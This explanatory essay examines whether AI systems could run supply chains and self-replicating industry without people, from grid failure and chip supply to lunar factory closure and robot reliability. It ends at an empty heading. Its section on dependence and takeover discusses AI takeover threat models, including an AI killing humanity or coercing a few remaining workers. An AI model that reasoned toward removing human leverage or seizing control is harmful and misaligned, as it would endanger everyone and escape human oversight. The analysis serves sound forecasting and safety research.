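# Fully automated supply chains and self-replicating production in AI takeover scenarios

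## What it would take for AI systems to do without people

In an AI takeover, AI systems gain decisive control over the world against people's will. Writers on the subject often assume that the AI systems would eventually run their own power stations, mines, factories and chip plants without human workers, and build more of them. No supply chain today is automated all the way from ore to finished computer. Whether one could exist and how quickly it could grow depend on engineering and economics as much as on AI, so people who agree about how capable AI systems will become can still disagree about both.

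To get an idea of how much AI systems depend on people now, suppose everyone disappeared tomorrow and all the machines were still running. What in a data centre would stop first, and what would stop after weeks, months and years?

### From the first hours to the fifth year

Without people, electricity would fail first. In *When the zombies take over, how long till the electricity fails?* (2004), Una answered a reader's joke question with a serious estimate of how long the North American grid would run unattended. Una had spent many months in power-plant control rooms and estimated each type of plant separately. Coal plants do worst, since at full output their bunkers hold between 8 and a little over 24 hours of coal, after which someone has to push more onto the conveyor with a bulldozer. An operator also has to respond to a critical alarm every one to three hours. Many coal plants would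 trip (shut themselves down and disconnect from the grid) within 12 to 18 hours. Gas turbines need less attention, but the pipelines that feed them would hold their pressure for only one to three days. Two nuclear operators thought a modern plant might run for a few days to a week. Most hydroelectric plants could last days or weeks.

Few plants would run that long, because failures spread through a connected grid. In the blackout of August 2003, more than 265 power plants shut down within a few hours, even though operators were on duty. Una guessed that scattered blackouts would begin within four to six hours and that most of the United States and Canada would be dark within 24.

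The estimate is informal, and the mix of plants has changed since (coal supplied about half of American electricity then and supplies far less now), so the exact hours are unreliable. RMI, an energy research institute, gives a similar limit of 24 hours or less for fossil-fuel plants, but says a small local grid that combines solar panels, storage and automatic controls could keep supplying power with little human attention.

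Most data centres could run for a few days after the grid failed. Most operators keep diesel generators on standby, according to Uptime Institute's *Energy crisis elevates the importance of fuel management* (2026). One Amazon data centre in Virginia has 93 of them, each of 2.5 megawatts. Latitude Media's *The data center boom is a diesel generator boom* reports that sites store up to 96 hours' worth of fuel, so without deliveries a typical data centre would lose power by the fifth day, though its computers would still work. The links between data centres would in many places fail sooner, because most telecommunications sites have batteries for only four to eight hours, though critical sites often have generators too (Practical Engineering, 2022).

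If the power stayed on, computers could run for years with no one near them. In 2018, Microsoft sank a sealed container with 864 servers off the Orkney Islands and left it on the seafloor for two years. The servers failed at one-eighth the rate of comparable machines on land, perhaps because the container was filled with dry nitrogen or because nobody was there to bump into them. However, the container drew its electricity from the local grid, and Microsoft planned to replace all the servers at such unattended sites about once every five years.

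Training runs on large numbers of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computation, are interrupted often. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a run of that size at Meta has a failure every 18 minutes. In a run on about 32,000 GPUs, hardware caused 78% of the interruptions, most often the GPU's own memory. Such failures are less of a problem for running finished models without people, because a group of servers that each run a finished model can lose one and carry on, while an ordinary training run stops when any one of its GPUs fails. Meta's software also already finds and removes many faulty servers by itself. *From Detection to Recovery* (Lablup, 2026) counted 17 failure events in 55 days on a cluster of 504 GPUs, where some kinds of fault could be fixed without a new part, by restarting the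 program, resetting the GPU or rebooting the server. The operators kept three of the 63 servers as spares.

Some faults need a technician. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites IBM's experience of hardware failure rates of 2–5% a month, with many failures requiring repair by the vendor. On the cluster that *SIGMA* (2025) describes, the schedules of outside servicing firms were the main cause of repair delays. On the pessimistic assumption that all of IBM's failures were permanent, between 54% and 78% of the machines would still work after a year and between 5% and 30% after five years. A Meta study that SpaceDaily cites found a failure rate of 9% a year, which would leave about 62% working after five years.

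Published figures for the working life of an AI chip range from two or three years, according to critics of the industry's accounting, to four to six, according to Nvidia, the largest designer of such chips. They disagree partly about when newer chips make an old one not worth running, which would hardly matter to an AI system with no newer chips to buy. Old hardware still in service is better evidence of how quickly chips physically wear out. Goedecke notes Google's claim to have eight-year-old AI chips in full use, and a February 2026 statement by the head of Amazon's cloud business that it had never retired a server with the A100, a chip that Nvidia began making in 2020. So with secure power and no repairs, an AI population might shrink for most of a decade before it died out. It could grow only by making its software more efficient.

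### Down the supply chain of one chip

Replacing a worn-out chip is a much larger undertaking than keeping one running. One of Nvidia's current Vera Rubin racks holds 72 GPUs, about 1,300 chips in all, and 1.3 million components, according to Nvidia figures reported by The Decoder. To build these systems, Nvidia relies on hundreds of suppliers, 150 of them in Taiwan, with more than 350 factories in 30 countries (NVIDIA, 2026).

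Those are only the suppliers near the end of the chain. The rack also needs pumps, pipes and heat exchangers for cooling, and transformers and switchgear for power. The GPU itself comes from a fabrication plant, or fab, where lithography machines print circuits onto silicon wafers using very pure gases and light-sensitive chemicals. The wafers start as high-purity quartz from specialised mines. The lithography machines come from other factories, which need precision machine tools that also have to be manufactured. Ships, trucks and aircraft carry goods between all these places, and people load, refuel and repair them. AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, adds that each step in making the most advanced chips depends on a few key companies in different parts of the world, and that much of what their engineers know is passed from person to person and isn't written in any manual.

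Each trade on the list depends on others. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a debate in the magazine Asterisk, the journalist Timothy B. Lee emphasises how scattered the work is. If a material comes from one mine in Chile, someone has to be at that mine. Someone also has to climb telephone poles to replace fibre-optic cable and crawl under buildings to connect it. Clara Collier, who led the discussion, doubts that anyone could separate the chips and energy that serve AI from the rest of the economy. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, guesses that tens of millions of people sustain today's AI systems, and Lee agrees. Cotra wants someone to map the whole supply chain, count how many steps people do and how many machines do, and track those numbers over time.

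### Self-sufficient AI and three weaker conditions

The term "self-sufficient AI" comes from a post that Cotra published in January 2026. It means a set of AI systems and their physical infrastructure (chips, the industry that makes and powers the chips, and robots to build and maintain that industry) that could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. Survival alone is not enough, so AI systems in a seafloor container powered by a dam would not qualify, because they make nothing. Over a long enough period, self-sufficient AI systems would also have to find new materials and sources of power as old ones ran short, and guard against dangers such as geomagnetic storms.

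Cotra proposed the milestone as a replacement for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which most definitions describe as AI that can do the cognitive work people do. Her milestone depends on deployment as well as ability. An AI system might be able to run a power plant through robots, but if people still run the power plants, there may be too few robots in place when they are needed. The distinction matters because AI's cognitive skills are improving fast. Clark reports in his newsletter that an AI system at the startup Physical Superintelligence had proved a conjecture about quantum computers, open since 2008, by the third day of its run. Such a proof needs no new mine or factory. Skilled reasoning can help design better machinery or work out an unfamiliar process from textbooks and trial and error, but people or machines still have to dig, cast and assemble. Even with people doing the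 work, a new AI data centre can be running within a year while the energy infrastructure to power it could take a decade, according to 404 Media's *Data Centers Are Easy to Build*.

Three other conditions look like self-sufficiency and fall short of it.

One is AI that directs human workers. Lee can picture a society in which an AI model makes all the high-level decisions and people with cameras and earpieces carry out its instructions. This would remove the need for human expertise, or much of it, but the hands would still be human, and the people could refuse. (Lee hopes they would.)

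A highly automated factory still needs people. In today's nearly automatic factories, a person often still picks things up and puts them down. Lee points out that it is usually cheaper to have a simple robot do 90% of a task and a worker set the box of parts beside it, so that the robot doesn't need to walk. Even a factory without such workers would depend on people elsewhere to supply its machines, spare parts and electricity.

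The closest condition to full independence from people is an economy that runs on robots but still needs a few human workers. Cotra and Lee disagree about how few. Cotra suggests that millions of robots might do almost everything while thousands of people handle the rest. Lee thinks it would take far more than thousands, because the 1% of a job that robots cannot do comes up at every mine and every cable, too many places for one small group to cover. His argument is strong if the remaining tasks stay spread across every trade, but much weaker if robots become general enough that those tasks are concentrated in a few places. Cotra also expects an ambiguous period in which nobody could tell how replaceable the last human workers were.

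### What copies itself, and how fast

A common picture of self-replication is one robot that builds another robot. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note from an institute that studies the effects of advanced AI, considers that unlikely. A humanoid robot contains motors, gears, batteries and chips, and it would have to carry a chip fab around with it to make all of its own parts. The more plausible replicating unit is a whole network of factories, in which some machines make parts for other machines, which make parts for others again, until every kind of machine in the network has a maker somewhere inside it. Most of these machines would look nothing like a person. Self-replicating production, in this sense, is a property of the set. A single missing item matters a great deal: a network that makes everything except its own bearings can expand only as far as its supply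 of bearings from outside, or its stockpile, will take it. (Engineers call the share of its own needs that such a system supplies its closure.)

A network that can copy itself grows in proportion to its size, as a population does. If its output grows at a constant rate *g*, the time in which it doubles is

doubling time = ln 2 / *g* ≈ 0.69 / *g*

With *g* at 0.7 a year, output doubles in about one year. (This rate is continuous, meaning that new machines immediately start making more machines. Growth of 70% added once at the end of the year would give only 1.7 times the output.) By Forethought's figures, the number of robots in the world most recently took six years to double, which is a *g* of about 0.12. An automated industry that began at a thousandth of the size it needed would have to double ten times, which would take ten years at one doubling a year and sixty years at one every six.

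The same formula assumes that the technology does not improve. Forethought reasons that if robots became twice as easy to make, the growth rate would double, which would halve the doubling time. It uses the term "industrial explosion" for the resulting process, in which robots and factories build more and better robots and factories at an increasing pace.

### Why dependence matters for takeover

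An AI system that relies on human labour, as today's systems do, would destroy itself by killing its labourers. AI Impacts makes this argument against the scenario, familiar from Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing, in which a superior AI kills everyone in the same second. AI Impacts grants that the AI might work out how to run the supply chain afterwards, but it would be risking its whole future on skills it had never tried. If it tried them first, people would notice, because chip manufacture is much harder to hide than a deceptive intention. The argument assumes an AI with long-term goals, for which survival is useful. An AI without such goals would have less reason to kill everyone, though AI Impacts does not rule out that it might.

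A reader of the post objected that it never considers the problem from the AI's side and so overlooks obvious partial remedies. The objection is partly right. Spare chips in a warehouse and a data centre beside a dam would give an AI years of extra time, which it could use if it were trying to learn quickly. But it would need robots already in place to make any use of that time, so the post's main point still holds for any AI without them.

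The argument does not rule out a takeover that leaves people alive and working. Cotra thinks it plausible that AI systems could firmly control the world while still depending on people for key physical tasks. The number of people needed would then matter. Tens of millions of workers in every country can strike, sabotage equipment or stay at home. IEEE Spectrum's *Powering Through the Pandemic* describes a milder form of this problem during the COVID-19 pandemic, when grid operators feared that mass illness among staff would leave plants and power lines inoperable. If the number falls to a few thousand or a few hundred, Cotra observes, a small group of coerced or willing helpers might be enough. How long people keep this leverage over AI systems depends on how fast robots and factories can take over the remaining work, which in turn depends on the doubling time of an industry that does not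 yet exist.

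## Self-replicating machines in theory and in practice

Whether an industry can copy itself is partly a question of logic. In lectures in 1948 and 1949, John von Neumann, a Hungarian-American mathematician and one of the founders of modern computing, refuted two versions of an old argument that self-replication is impossible. The first is that a machine would need a complete description of itself to make a duplicate. Because the description would be part of the machine, it would have to include a description of the description, and so on without end. The second is that machines can only make things simpler than themselves, just as an assembly line can make cars but cars can't build an assembly line.

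### Von Neumann's constructor

His machine has three working parts and a tape. The constructor (A) can build any machine from a fixed range of part types, given a description of that machine. The copier (B) duplicates tapes. The controller (C) decides which of them runs when. The tape (D) describes A, B and C, but not itself. Reproduction then goes like this:

1. The controller feeds the tape to the constructor, which follows it as a set of instructions and builds a new A, B and C. The new machine has no tape yet.
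2. The controller feeds the same tape to the copier, which duplicates it mark by mark without interpreting it.
3. The controller puts the duplicate into the new machine and switches it on.

There are now two copies of A + B + C + D. The design avoids the infinite regress because the tape doesn't have to describe itself. The machine only has to copy it, which it can do without interpreting it. Living cells also use their DNA in both ways, reading it to make proteins and copying it for their offspring, though von Neumann worked out his scheme before anyone knew the structure of DNA. Any change to the tape passes to all later copies, so the machines can improve over generations.

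Von Neumann first pictured a robot in a sea of spare parts. It picks up a part, checks whether the tape calls for it, throws it back if not, and joins the right ones together. He was dissatisfied with this version because it was hard to treat mathematically, so he moved to an endless grid of squares. Each square is in one of 29 states, and its next state depends on its present one and on those of its four neighbours. On the grid he could design a constructor and prove that it worked. The first complete implementation, with slightly different rules, came only in 1995. Its tape was 23 times as long as its body and a single copy took 63 billion steps, so its designers published it without having seen it reproduce. (The Von Neumann growth rate, which concerns how fast an economy can expand, is a different result by the same man.)

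The proof shows little more than that self-reproduction involves no contradiction. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) points out that the robot in the sea of parts doesn't have to make its components, which are fairly sophisticated. On the grid, a square weighs nothing, uses no fuel, never wears out and always fits its neighbours exactly. Stray signals also easily disrupt the grid machine, and it can't determine the state of an unfamiliar square, which severely limits its ability to repair anything.

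How hard it is for a machine to copy itself depends heavily on what it starts with. Freitas and Gilbreath imagine a row of industrial robots, each complete except for one fuse. The first robot plugs a fuse into its neighbour, making a second working robot. In a sense the first has reproduced, but somebody else did nearly all the work of building the second. A machine that could build its double from a cloud of loose atoms would be at the other extreme. Freitas and Gilbreath suggest measuring the difficulty by the length of the shortest program that can do the job. They cite about a million bits for von Neumann's grid machine and estimate up to a million times as many for a factory that starts from bare soil.

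### A hundred tonnes on the Moon

In the summer of 1980, NASA and the American Society for Engineering Education held a ten-week study at the University of Santa Clara, where one team set out to design a factory that could use lunar soil to build more factories on the Moon. According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004), self-replicating robots had by then appeared in various popular writings, and the idea had "acid-tongued opponents as well as supporters".

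In the team's main design, a 100-tonne "seed" lands and unpacks itself over a year. Paving robots melt the soil with focused sunlight to make a floor of basalt slabs. Mining robots dig soil and haul it to a chemical plant, which uses hydrofluoric acid to extract the useful elements. A fabrication section casts parts and trims them with lasers, and assembly robots put them together. A roof of solar cells covers everything. The factory starts as a disc 120 metres across and grows outward from its edge. Freitas and Gilbreath give these masses:

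| Subsystem | Estimated mass (tonnes) |
|---|---|
| Chemical processing | 15.3–76.4 |
| Solar canopy | 22 |
| Parts fabrication | 0.1–20.4 |
| Paving robots | 12 |
| Mining robots | 4.4 |
| Mobile assembly and repair robots | 4 |
| Warehouse, transport vehicles and navigation beacons | 3 |
| Central computer | 2.2 |
| Fixed assembly robots | 0.1–1.2 |
| Total | 63–146 |

The low end of the total excludes the plant that would make the factory's electronics, for which the team allowed 3 tonnes. That allowance now looks very optimistic, because chips are the hardest thing for the factory to produce on its own, and one of today's most advanced lithography machines weighs more than the entire seed.

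The team chose the seed mass before it had a detailed design. A hundred tonnes was roughly what four Apollo missions could have landed, it lay between earlier estimates for similar factories, and NASA's former administrator had used the figure in speeches. The replication time of one year was a "strawman", a value assumed for the sake of argument. The team then estimated how heavy each subsystem would have to be to make 100 tonnes of machinery in a year. The total was 63 to 146 tonnes, so the team considered the design tentatively feasible. This shows that the assumptions are roughly consistent with one another, but it falls far short of a detailed design.

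In the team's growth table, one working year takes two calendar years, presumably because a solar-powered factory is idle during the two-week lunar night. If each factory spends a working year building one copy of itself, there are 512 factories after ten working years, or twenty calendar years, and together they can make 51,200 tonnes a year.

Freitas and Gilbreath also give a much more striking figure for the same date, over a million tonnes a year. To get it, they assume that all existing factories work together on the next one. Two factories then need half a year to build a third, three need a third of a year to build a fourth, and the time *T* to reach *N* factories is

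*T* = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*N*

With continuous rather than year-end growth, the number of factories eventually multiplies by about 2.72 every working year instead of 2. After ten working years, there are 12,367 factories instead of 512. This requires every new machine to be useful as soon as it is finished, and a thousand factories to be able to share one building job without interfering with each other.

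Freitas (1981) wrote that existing automation technology made it feasible to design a self-replicating factory, but nobody has built one in the 45 years since.

### What it takes to close the loop

Closure comes in several kinds. A factory has matter closure if it can obtain and process every material it is made of, and parts closure if it can make and assemble every component. It has energy closure if it generates enough power, in the right form, to build its copy, and information closure if it controls the whole process without outside supervision. A factory run by operators on Earth lacks information closure even if it has the other three. A factory must also make enough of each part quickly enough, since one that makes bearings too slowly won't finish its copy on time.

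Parts closure is tricky because each gap needs a new machine to fill it, and the new machine has parts of its own. Suppose a design begins with *P* parts, and that being able to make each part adds an average of *m* new parts to the list. If *m* is less than 1, the list grows to

*P* (1 + *m* + *m*² + …) = *P* / (1 − *m*)

If *m* is 0.5, the list doubles; if it is 0.9, the list becomes ten times as long; and if it is 1 or more, the list never ends. The team argued that the list must end, because the world's machines contain a finite number of kinds of part, so a finite set of machines can make them all. This is true, but that set might be most of world industry. Freitas and Gilbreath concede that nobody knows the minimum size of a self-sufficient machine economy.

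For materials, the team did calculate closure. For each chemical element, it worked out how many kilograms of soil the factory would have to process for each kilogram of machinery:

*R* = *O* / (*E* × *I*)

*O* is the element's share of the machinery, *I* its share of the soil, and *E* the fraction that the chemical plant recovers, which the team set at 93% throughout. If the machinery were half iron, *R* would be about 4, because lunar soil is 13% iron. If it were just 1% copper, *R* would be about 750, because the soil contains only 14 parts of copper per million. The element with the highest *R* determines how much soil the robots have to dig, since that much soil also contains enough of the other elements.

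A factory with the same mix of 84 elements as American industry would need to process 2,984 kilograms of soil per kilogram of machinery to reach full closure. The lunar design would need only 45 kilograms because it uses just 18 elements (its wiring, for instance, is aluminium insulated with spun basalt). In every case the team examined, the first 90% of closure took between 2 and 14 kilograms of soil per kilogram of machinery, and the last few percent took ten to a thousand times as much.

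These results cover only the supply of elements, not whether the factory could turn them into a good ball bearing. Freitas and Gilbreath mention closure of 90–96% for manufacturing in space, but the figure comes from earlier studies of plants that weren't meant to replicate. The other 4–10% would come from Earth as "vitamin parts", which are light but hard to make, such as microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments.

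### Why 96% may not be enough

Importing the last 4% sounds like a small concession. Take a 100-tonne factory with 96% closure that can build a copy of itself in a year. Each copy needs 4 tonnes of imports. If the supplier can deliver 40 tonnes a year, there can be at most ten new copies a year, however many factories are waiting to build one. In general, for a factory of mass *M* with closure *c* and a yearly import supply *S*,

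copies per year ≤ *S* / (*M* × (1 − *c*))

The limit has no effect for the first four years, while the number of factories doubles each year from 1 to 16. In the fifth year, 16 factories could build 16 copies, but there are imports for only ten, so the total rises to 26 and then grows by ten a year. After ten years there are 76 factories, whereas full closure would have given 1,024. If factories wear out after 20 years, even this linear growth cannot continue past 200, because at that point all of each year's ten sets of imports go into replacements.

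Better closure raises the limit but doesn't remove it. At 99% closure, each copy needs one tonne of imports, so the same supply allows 40 copies a year, and growth still becomes linear once it reaches that rate. Exponential growth can continue only if closure is complete or imports also grow exponentially. AI systems that had plenty of robots but bought their chips from human-run plants would face the same limit, and people could slow their growth further by selling them fewer chips.

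Percentages by mass also make the gap look smaller than it is, because a robot is useless without its processor, even if the processor is a tiny fraction of its weight.

### Starting with imports and giving them up

*Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization* (Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues, 2016), from a later NASA group, starts from the problem of imports. It models a lunar industry that begins well short of self-replication and reaches it over six generations of equipment. The first set weighs only 7.7 tonnes and contains five small excavators, two chemical plants, a metal refinery, a machine that makes solar cells, eight 3D printers and three humanoid robots. People on Earth steer the robots at first.

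This set can only build a cruder version of itself, made from poor alloys and 2.5 times as heavy for the same job. Later generations gradually return to modern standards. At first, complete electronics come from Earth. The third generation makes 90% of its electronics on the Moon and imports the chips, the fourth makes 95%, the fifth makes 99% and has its own lithography machines, and the sixth makes everything. In the slow version, rockets land 12 tonnes of equipment over about 20 years, and the industry ends up with 156 tonnes of machinery and 60 humanoid robots. In the fast version, rockets land 41 tonnes, and the industry ends up with as much as 40,000 tonnes of machinery and 100,000 robots.

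Metzger and colleagues also ran the model without any chip-making on the Moon. The mass that rockets had to deliver grew exponentially with the industry, and within a few decades the chips alone became too expensive to launch. The 96% factory has the same problem, because whatever it can't make must be imported in growing amounts as it replicates.

The weak point is that the group entered the closure figures into a spreadsheet as targets. The model tracks mass, energy and production time, but it doesn't show how robots would build a lithography machine. Metzger and colleagues expect that after another couple of decades of progress, robots will do this as easily as people do on Earth. The results are also sensitive to manufacturing speed and sunlight. At the speed of the 3D printers then on sale, each generation might need ten years to build the next, so the group suggests casting many of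 the parts instead. If the solar panels get sunlight 40% of the time rather than 70%, growth falls by more than a factor of ten.

The group avoids the word "self-replicator" because it doesn't want every site to contain a complete set of machines. One laboratory could make chips for the whole Moon. This arrangement is close to Forethought's network of factories and is easier to achieve than a factory in a box.

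### What people have actually built

The 1980 team proposed a series of increasingly difficult tests. A robot would first assemble a copy of itself from finished parts, and the copy would have to do the same. In later tests, the robot would get only metal bars, sheets and ingots, and would have to make the parts and the machines that produce them. In the last test, it would get only soil and ore. Nearly all self-replicating machines built since then start from finished parts, as in the first test.

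In 2005 Victor Zykov, Hod Lipson and colleagues at Cornell University built a robot from four identical cubes, each about 10 centimetres wide. Each cube could swivel about its diagonal and grip its neighbours with electromagnets. The stack of cubes bent over, picked up new ones and piled them into a second stack of four within a few minutes. People supplied the cubes fully assembled, with motors, magnets and electronics inside, and kept placing new ones where the robot would pick them up.

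Other engineers have tried to start with simpler parts. Gregory Chirikjian's group at Johns Hopkins University built a robot in 2007 that assembled a copy of itself from seven subsystems, and another in 2010 that worked with simpler components. In 2025, Philippe Wyder, Lipson and colleagues demonstrated robots made of motorised bars that grow by attaching more bars. One of them picked up an extra bar and used it like a walking stick, which made it about two-thirds faster downhill. These robots grew and improved themselves but did not replicate, and people had again manufactured the bars.

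RepRap, a project that Adrian Bowyer started at the University of Bath in 2005, developed a desktop 3D printer that makes parts for other RepRaps out of plastic filament. Early models could print about half of their own parts (by number, excluding nuts and bolts), mostly brackets, gears and similar pieces. The owner had to buy the motors, circuit boards, heated nozzle, metal rods, bearings and belts, and assemble the printer by hand. About 4,500 of the machines existed within two and a half years. A workshop with about a dozen different machine tools can make nearly all of the parts for those tools, but a machinist has to direct the cutting and assemble the results.

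In 2021, Sam Kriegman and colleagues described self-replicating "xenobots", which are swimming clumps of a few thousand cells from frog embryos. In a dish of loose frog cells, the xenobots pushed the cells into heaps, and a large enough heap developed into another swimming clump over several days. The process normally died out after a generation or two, but it lasted longer when the xenobots had a Pac-Man shape found by a computer search. The parent only gathered the cells, which were supplied alive and already contained all the machinery needed to stick together, grow the hairs they swim with and move. This makes the process much closer to the robot with the fuse than to a bacterium, which builds its copy from simple nutrients.

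Moses and Chirikjian reviewed the field in 2020, in a survey that *More Recent Developments* describes as mainly about physical replicators. They treated self-replication from raw materials as a goal and set out the principles for reaching it, but nobody appears to have done so since.

### The economy already copies itself

There is a good case that self-replication does not still have to be invented, which makes this record less discouraging. Freitas and Gilbreath observe that an industrial economy with people in it already makes all of its own machines, including the machines that make machines. Steelworks contain steel, for example, and machine tools are made in factories full of machine tools. The world economy has always had closure of matter, parts and energy, with no vitamin parts from outside, and it has grown enormously. People supply the rest of what it needs, including much of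 the control, assembly and repair.

If that is right, robots that stack cubes are poor evidence about whether an automated industry is near or far off, because a working process of replication already exists and the remaining task is to replace the people in it. That task is easier in one respect than building the lunar factory, which had to fit into 100 tonnes, so its designers had to cut the number of elements and worry about every bearing. AI systems on Earth could start with all the existing mines and factories, and would need a compact design only if they wanted to do without most of the economy.

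In another respect the task is harder, because the world's industry is spread over millions of workplaces designed for human hands. Freitas and Gilbreath suggested that people might live in the lunar factory and help it reproduce. An industry without people would need robots that can do those helpers' work, including unplanned repairs.

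## What robots can do without human help

People living in the lunar factory would have handled objects that vary slightly and repaired whatever broke. Robots in late 2026 are getting much better at handling varied objects, but people still do nearly all the repairs.

Videos are a poor guide to what robots can do by themselves. A robot that folds a shirt on camera may be autonomous, or a person in another room may be moving its arms with a headset and hand controllers, a practice called teleoperation. According to Engadget's *Google's new Gemini Robotics 2 platform allows for 'intelligent whole-body control'*, a high-profile demonstration of Tesla's humanoid robot, Optimus, relied on teleoperators. Even an autonomous robot may have practised only the chore in the video, at the same table and under the same lights.

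### From camera images to joint movements

For decades, engineers programmed every motion of an industrial robot in advance. The newer method is to train one large neural network, known as a vision-language-action model, to control the robot from what its cameras see. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, describe such a model from Physical Intelligence, a robotics startup, which makes espresso, folds laundry and assembles cardboard boxes. The robot has two arms with six joints each, two-fingered grippers and three cameras, one between the arms and one on each wrist. It works like this:

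1. The model receives the camera images, the current positions of the joints and grippers, and an instruction such as "make me an espresso".
2. It generates a few words of text that name the next step, such as "pick up the coffee cup".
3. A separate part of the network turns all this into a short sequence of joint angles and gripper commands. It starts from random numbers and refines them into a smooth movement.
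4. The robot carries out the commands at a rate of 50 a second. New images come in, and the cycle starts again.

Physical Intelligence built the model on Gemma 3, a Google model that can interpret images and language. The model then learned to move by imitating tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations on many kinds of robot. Imitation has two well-known weaknesses. The robot can't become better than the people it copies, and its small errors add up until it reaches a situation that no demonstration covers.

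So the robot also learns from its own attempts, by reinforcement learning. People mark each attempt as a success or a failure. A second network learns from these marks to look at the scene and estimate how many time steps remain until the task is done. Each movement then gets a score, called its advantage. For a movement that takes *N* steps,

advantage = steps remaining before − steps remaining after − *N*

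Suppose an estimated 500 steps remain before a one-second movement (50 steps) and 400 remain after it. The advantage is 500 − 400 − 50 = 50, so the robot is now a second ahead of where it was expected to be. If it fumbles the cup, the estimate goes up and the advantage is negative. During training, each movement has a label showing whether its advantage was above or below a threshold. When engineers deploy the robot, they set the label to "positive", and the model produces the kind of movement that had that label in training. People also sometimes take over the controls mid-attempt to show the robot how to recover from a mistake.

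### Success rates, speed and streaks

This practice more than doubled the number of espressos the robot finished per hour and roughly halved its failures. It then succeeded in over 90% of attempts at every task Amin and colleagues measured except the hardest kind of laundry, button-up shirts. A double espresso had to be ready within 200 seconds, and a box had to be folded, labelled and stacked within ten minutes. Most of the failures with boxes happened because the robot ran out of time. In longer runs, it made espresso for 13 hours straight and folded unfamiliar clothes in a new home for more than two hours without interruption.

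Those results took a lot of human work. For the box task, the robot practiced in two rounds, each with 600 attempts on its own and 360 in which a person could step in. People also had to judge the attempts and reset the scene between them.

Generalist AI, another startup, claims higher reliability. Hernández Dalas (2026), in *Generalist introduces GEN-1 general-purpose model for physical AI*, reports that the model folded 86 T-shirts in a row, serviced a robot vacuum cleaner more than 200 times in a row and packed more than 1,800 blocks in a row. If a robot succeeds *n* times in a row, its true failure rate is probably below 3/*n* (with 95% confidence), which gives upper limits of 3.5% for the T-shirts, 1.5% for the vacuum cleaner and under 0.2% for the blocks. These limits assume that nobody picked the best streak out of several, which companies have a strong incentive to do. *Vision Language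 Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026), a review, gives a success rate of 99.4% over more than 24 hours for a commercial robot from Dyna Robotics, but warns that companies report such rates themselves, under conditions that they define.

Even a 99.4% success rate would be too low for some purposes. If a product takes 100 operations to assemble and every one has to go right, a robot with that success rate will finish only 55% of products without an error (0.994^100 ≈ 0.55). A robot has far more than 100 parts. An industry that makes its own robots would need either much higher reliability or robots that can detect and correct their own mistakes.

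Tests by companies that would use the robots have gone less well. *A Factory-Floor Deployment Case Study of VLA Pipelines for Industrial Packaging Task* (Zhu, Schmitt et al., 2026) describes how Siemens engineers adapted an older Physical Intelligence model to one job in a factory in Erlangen, Germany. The robot had to take a transparent bag containing a cable and a manual from a pile and tuck it into a cardboard box so that the lid would close. The engineers collected 2,535 demonstrations, about ten hours' worth, and kept the box, bin and lighting fixed, but the success rate still "did not meet expectations". In 65% of the failures, some of the bag's contents stayed on top of the product, and in 23%, the robot grabbed more than one bag. A better result was probably possible, since the team had only about two weeks in the factory and didn't use reinforcement learning. But the test covered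 only one task at one workstation, out of the hundreds in a factory.

Speed is also a problem. *Introducing PhAIL* describes a public test in which a robot arm moves items from one tote to another, hundreds of times per model, without the operator knowing which of four models is in control. In April 2026 the best of these openly available models worked at 5% of a person's speed and ran for about four minutes before it needed help. Commercial systems do better. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in AI, estimates that robots in general are three to ten times slower than people, but points out that a robot can make up for this by working 20 hours a day. Such a robot would do between 25% and 83% as much work as a person on an eight-hour shift.

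Robots' most varied abilities are the least well measured. In July 2026 Google DeepMind announced a model that controls a whole humanoid, including its legs. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a robot that walked to a table, picked up a watering can and put it in a bin on a low shelf. With a five-fingered hand that can move in 22 ways, the model tied knots and sealed a plastic bag. The announcement gives no success rates, and Parada concedes that the robots need to become faster and more precise. Engadget reports that Google had trained the model on every task in the video.

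Epoch AI found that engineers had tuned most robots to a specific task in a specific setting, and it advises against assuming that a skill will transfer unless someone has shown that it does. An industry without people would keep producing tasks that no engineer had prepared for, so how quickly a robot learns new tasks may matter more than how well it performs familiar ones. Generalist AI's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* reports a success rate of 83% on short tasks after five minutes of data for each, and 59% after the model had seen 3 to 12 seconds of demonstration. The tasks are single actions and the figures are the company's own, but two years ago a robot would typically have needed hundreds of demonstrations.

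### Factories with the lights off

Some factories ran without people for much longer, well before these models existed. Since 2001, robots at FANUC, a Japanese robot maker, have built other robots for up to 30 days at a time with nobody on the floor. Engineers call this a lights-out factory, because machines can work in the dark. Xiaomi, a Chinese electronics company, says its phone factory in Beijing runs around the clock and can make ten million phones a year.

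Such factories work by removing variety. Every part arrives in the same position, facing the same way, and the robot repeats a motion that an engineer programmed and tested. Most of the world's industrial robots (more than 4.6 million in 2024, according to the International Federation of Robotics) work like this. People maintain the machines, replace worn tools, clear jams and find out why the quality has dropped. When the product changes, they also rebuild and reprogram the line, which can take weeks. A run of 30 days without people therefore shows that machines can do the routine work, but it is much weaker evidence that they could keep an industry going for years and build new kinds of factory as it grows.

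Companies have so far given humanoid robots routine jobs, though the robots are meant to take on the work left over from other automation. The best-documented case is at a BMW plant in South Carolina, where humanoids made by the startup Figure put sheet-metal parts into a welding fixture. By Figure's account, they loaded more than 90,000 parts in about 1,250 hours, which is less than a full-time employee works in a year. *ROSA* (2026), which proposes software for running fleets of robots, describes the near future as a "robot factory" where robots carry out known tasks and people handle the exceptions. Amazon's warehouses already work that way, with staff who step in when a robot fails or is uncertain.

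The number of people needed to look after robots depends on how often the robots need help. The package-sorting machines of Ambi Robotics drop a package a few times an hour, according to its co-founder Ken Goldberg (2025) in *Closing the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics*. If each machine drops three packages an hour and each drop takes a person one minute to fix, one person can look after 20 machines. Human operators help Waymo's driverless taxis remotely, guiding them through unfamiliar situations. An AI system could take over that remote work without a body, but it would need another robot to pick up dropped packages.

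### Hands, data or control

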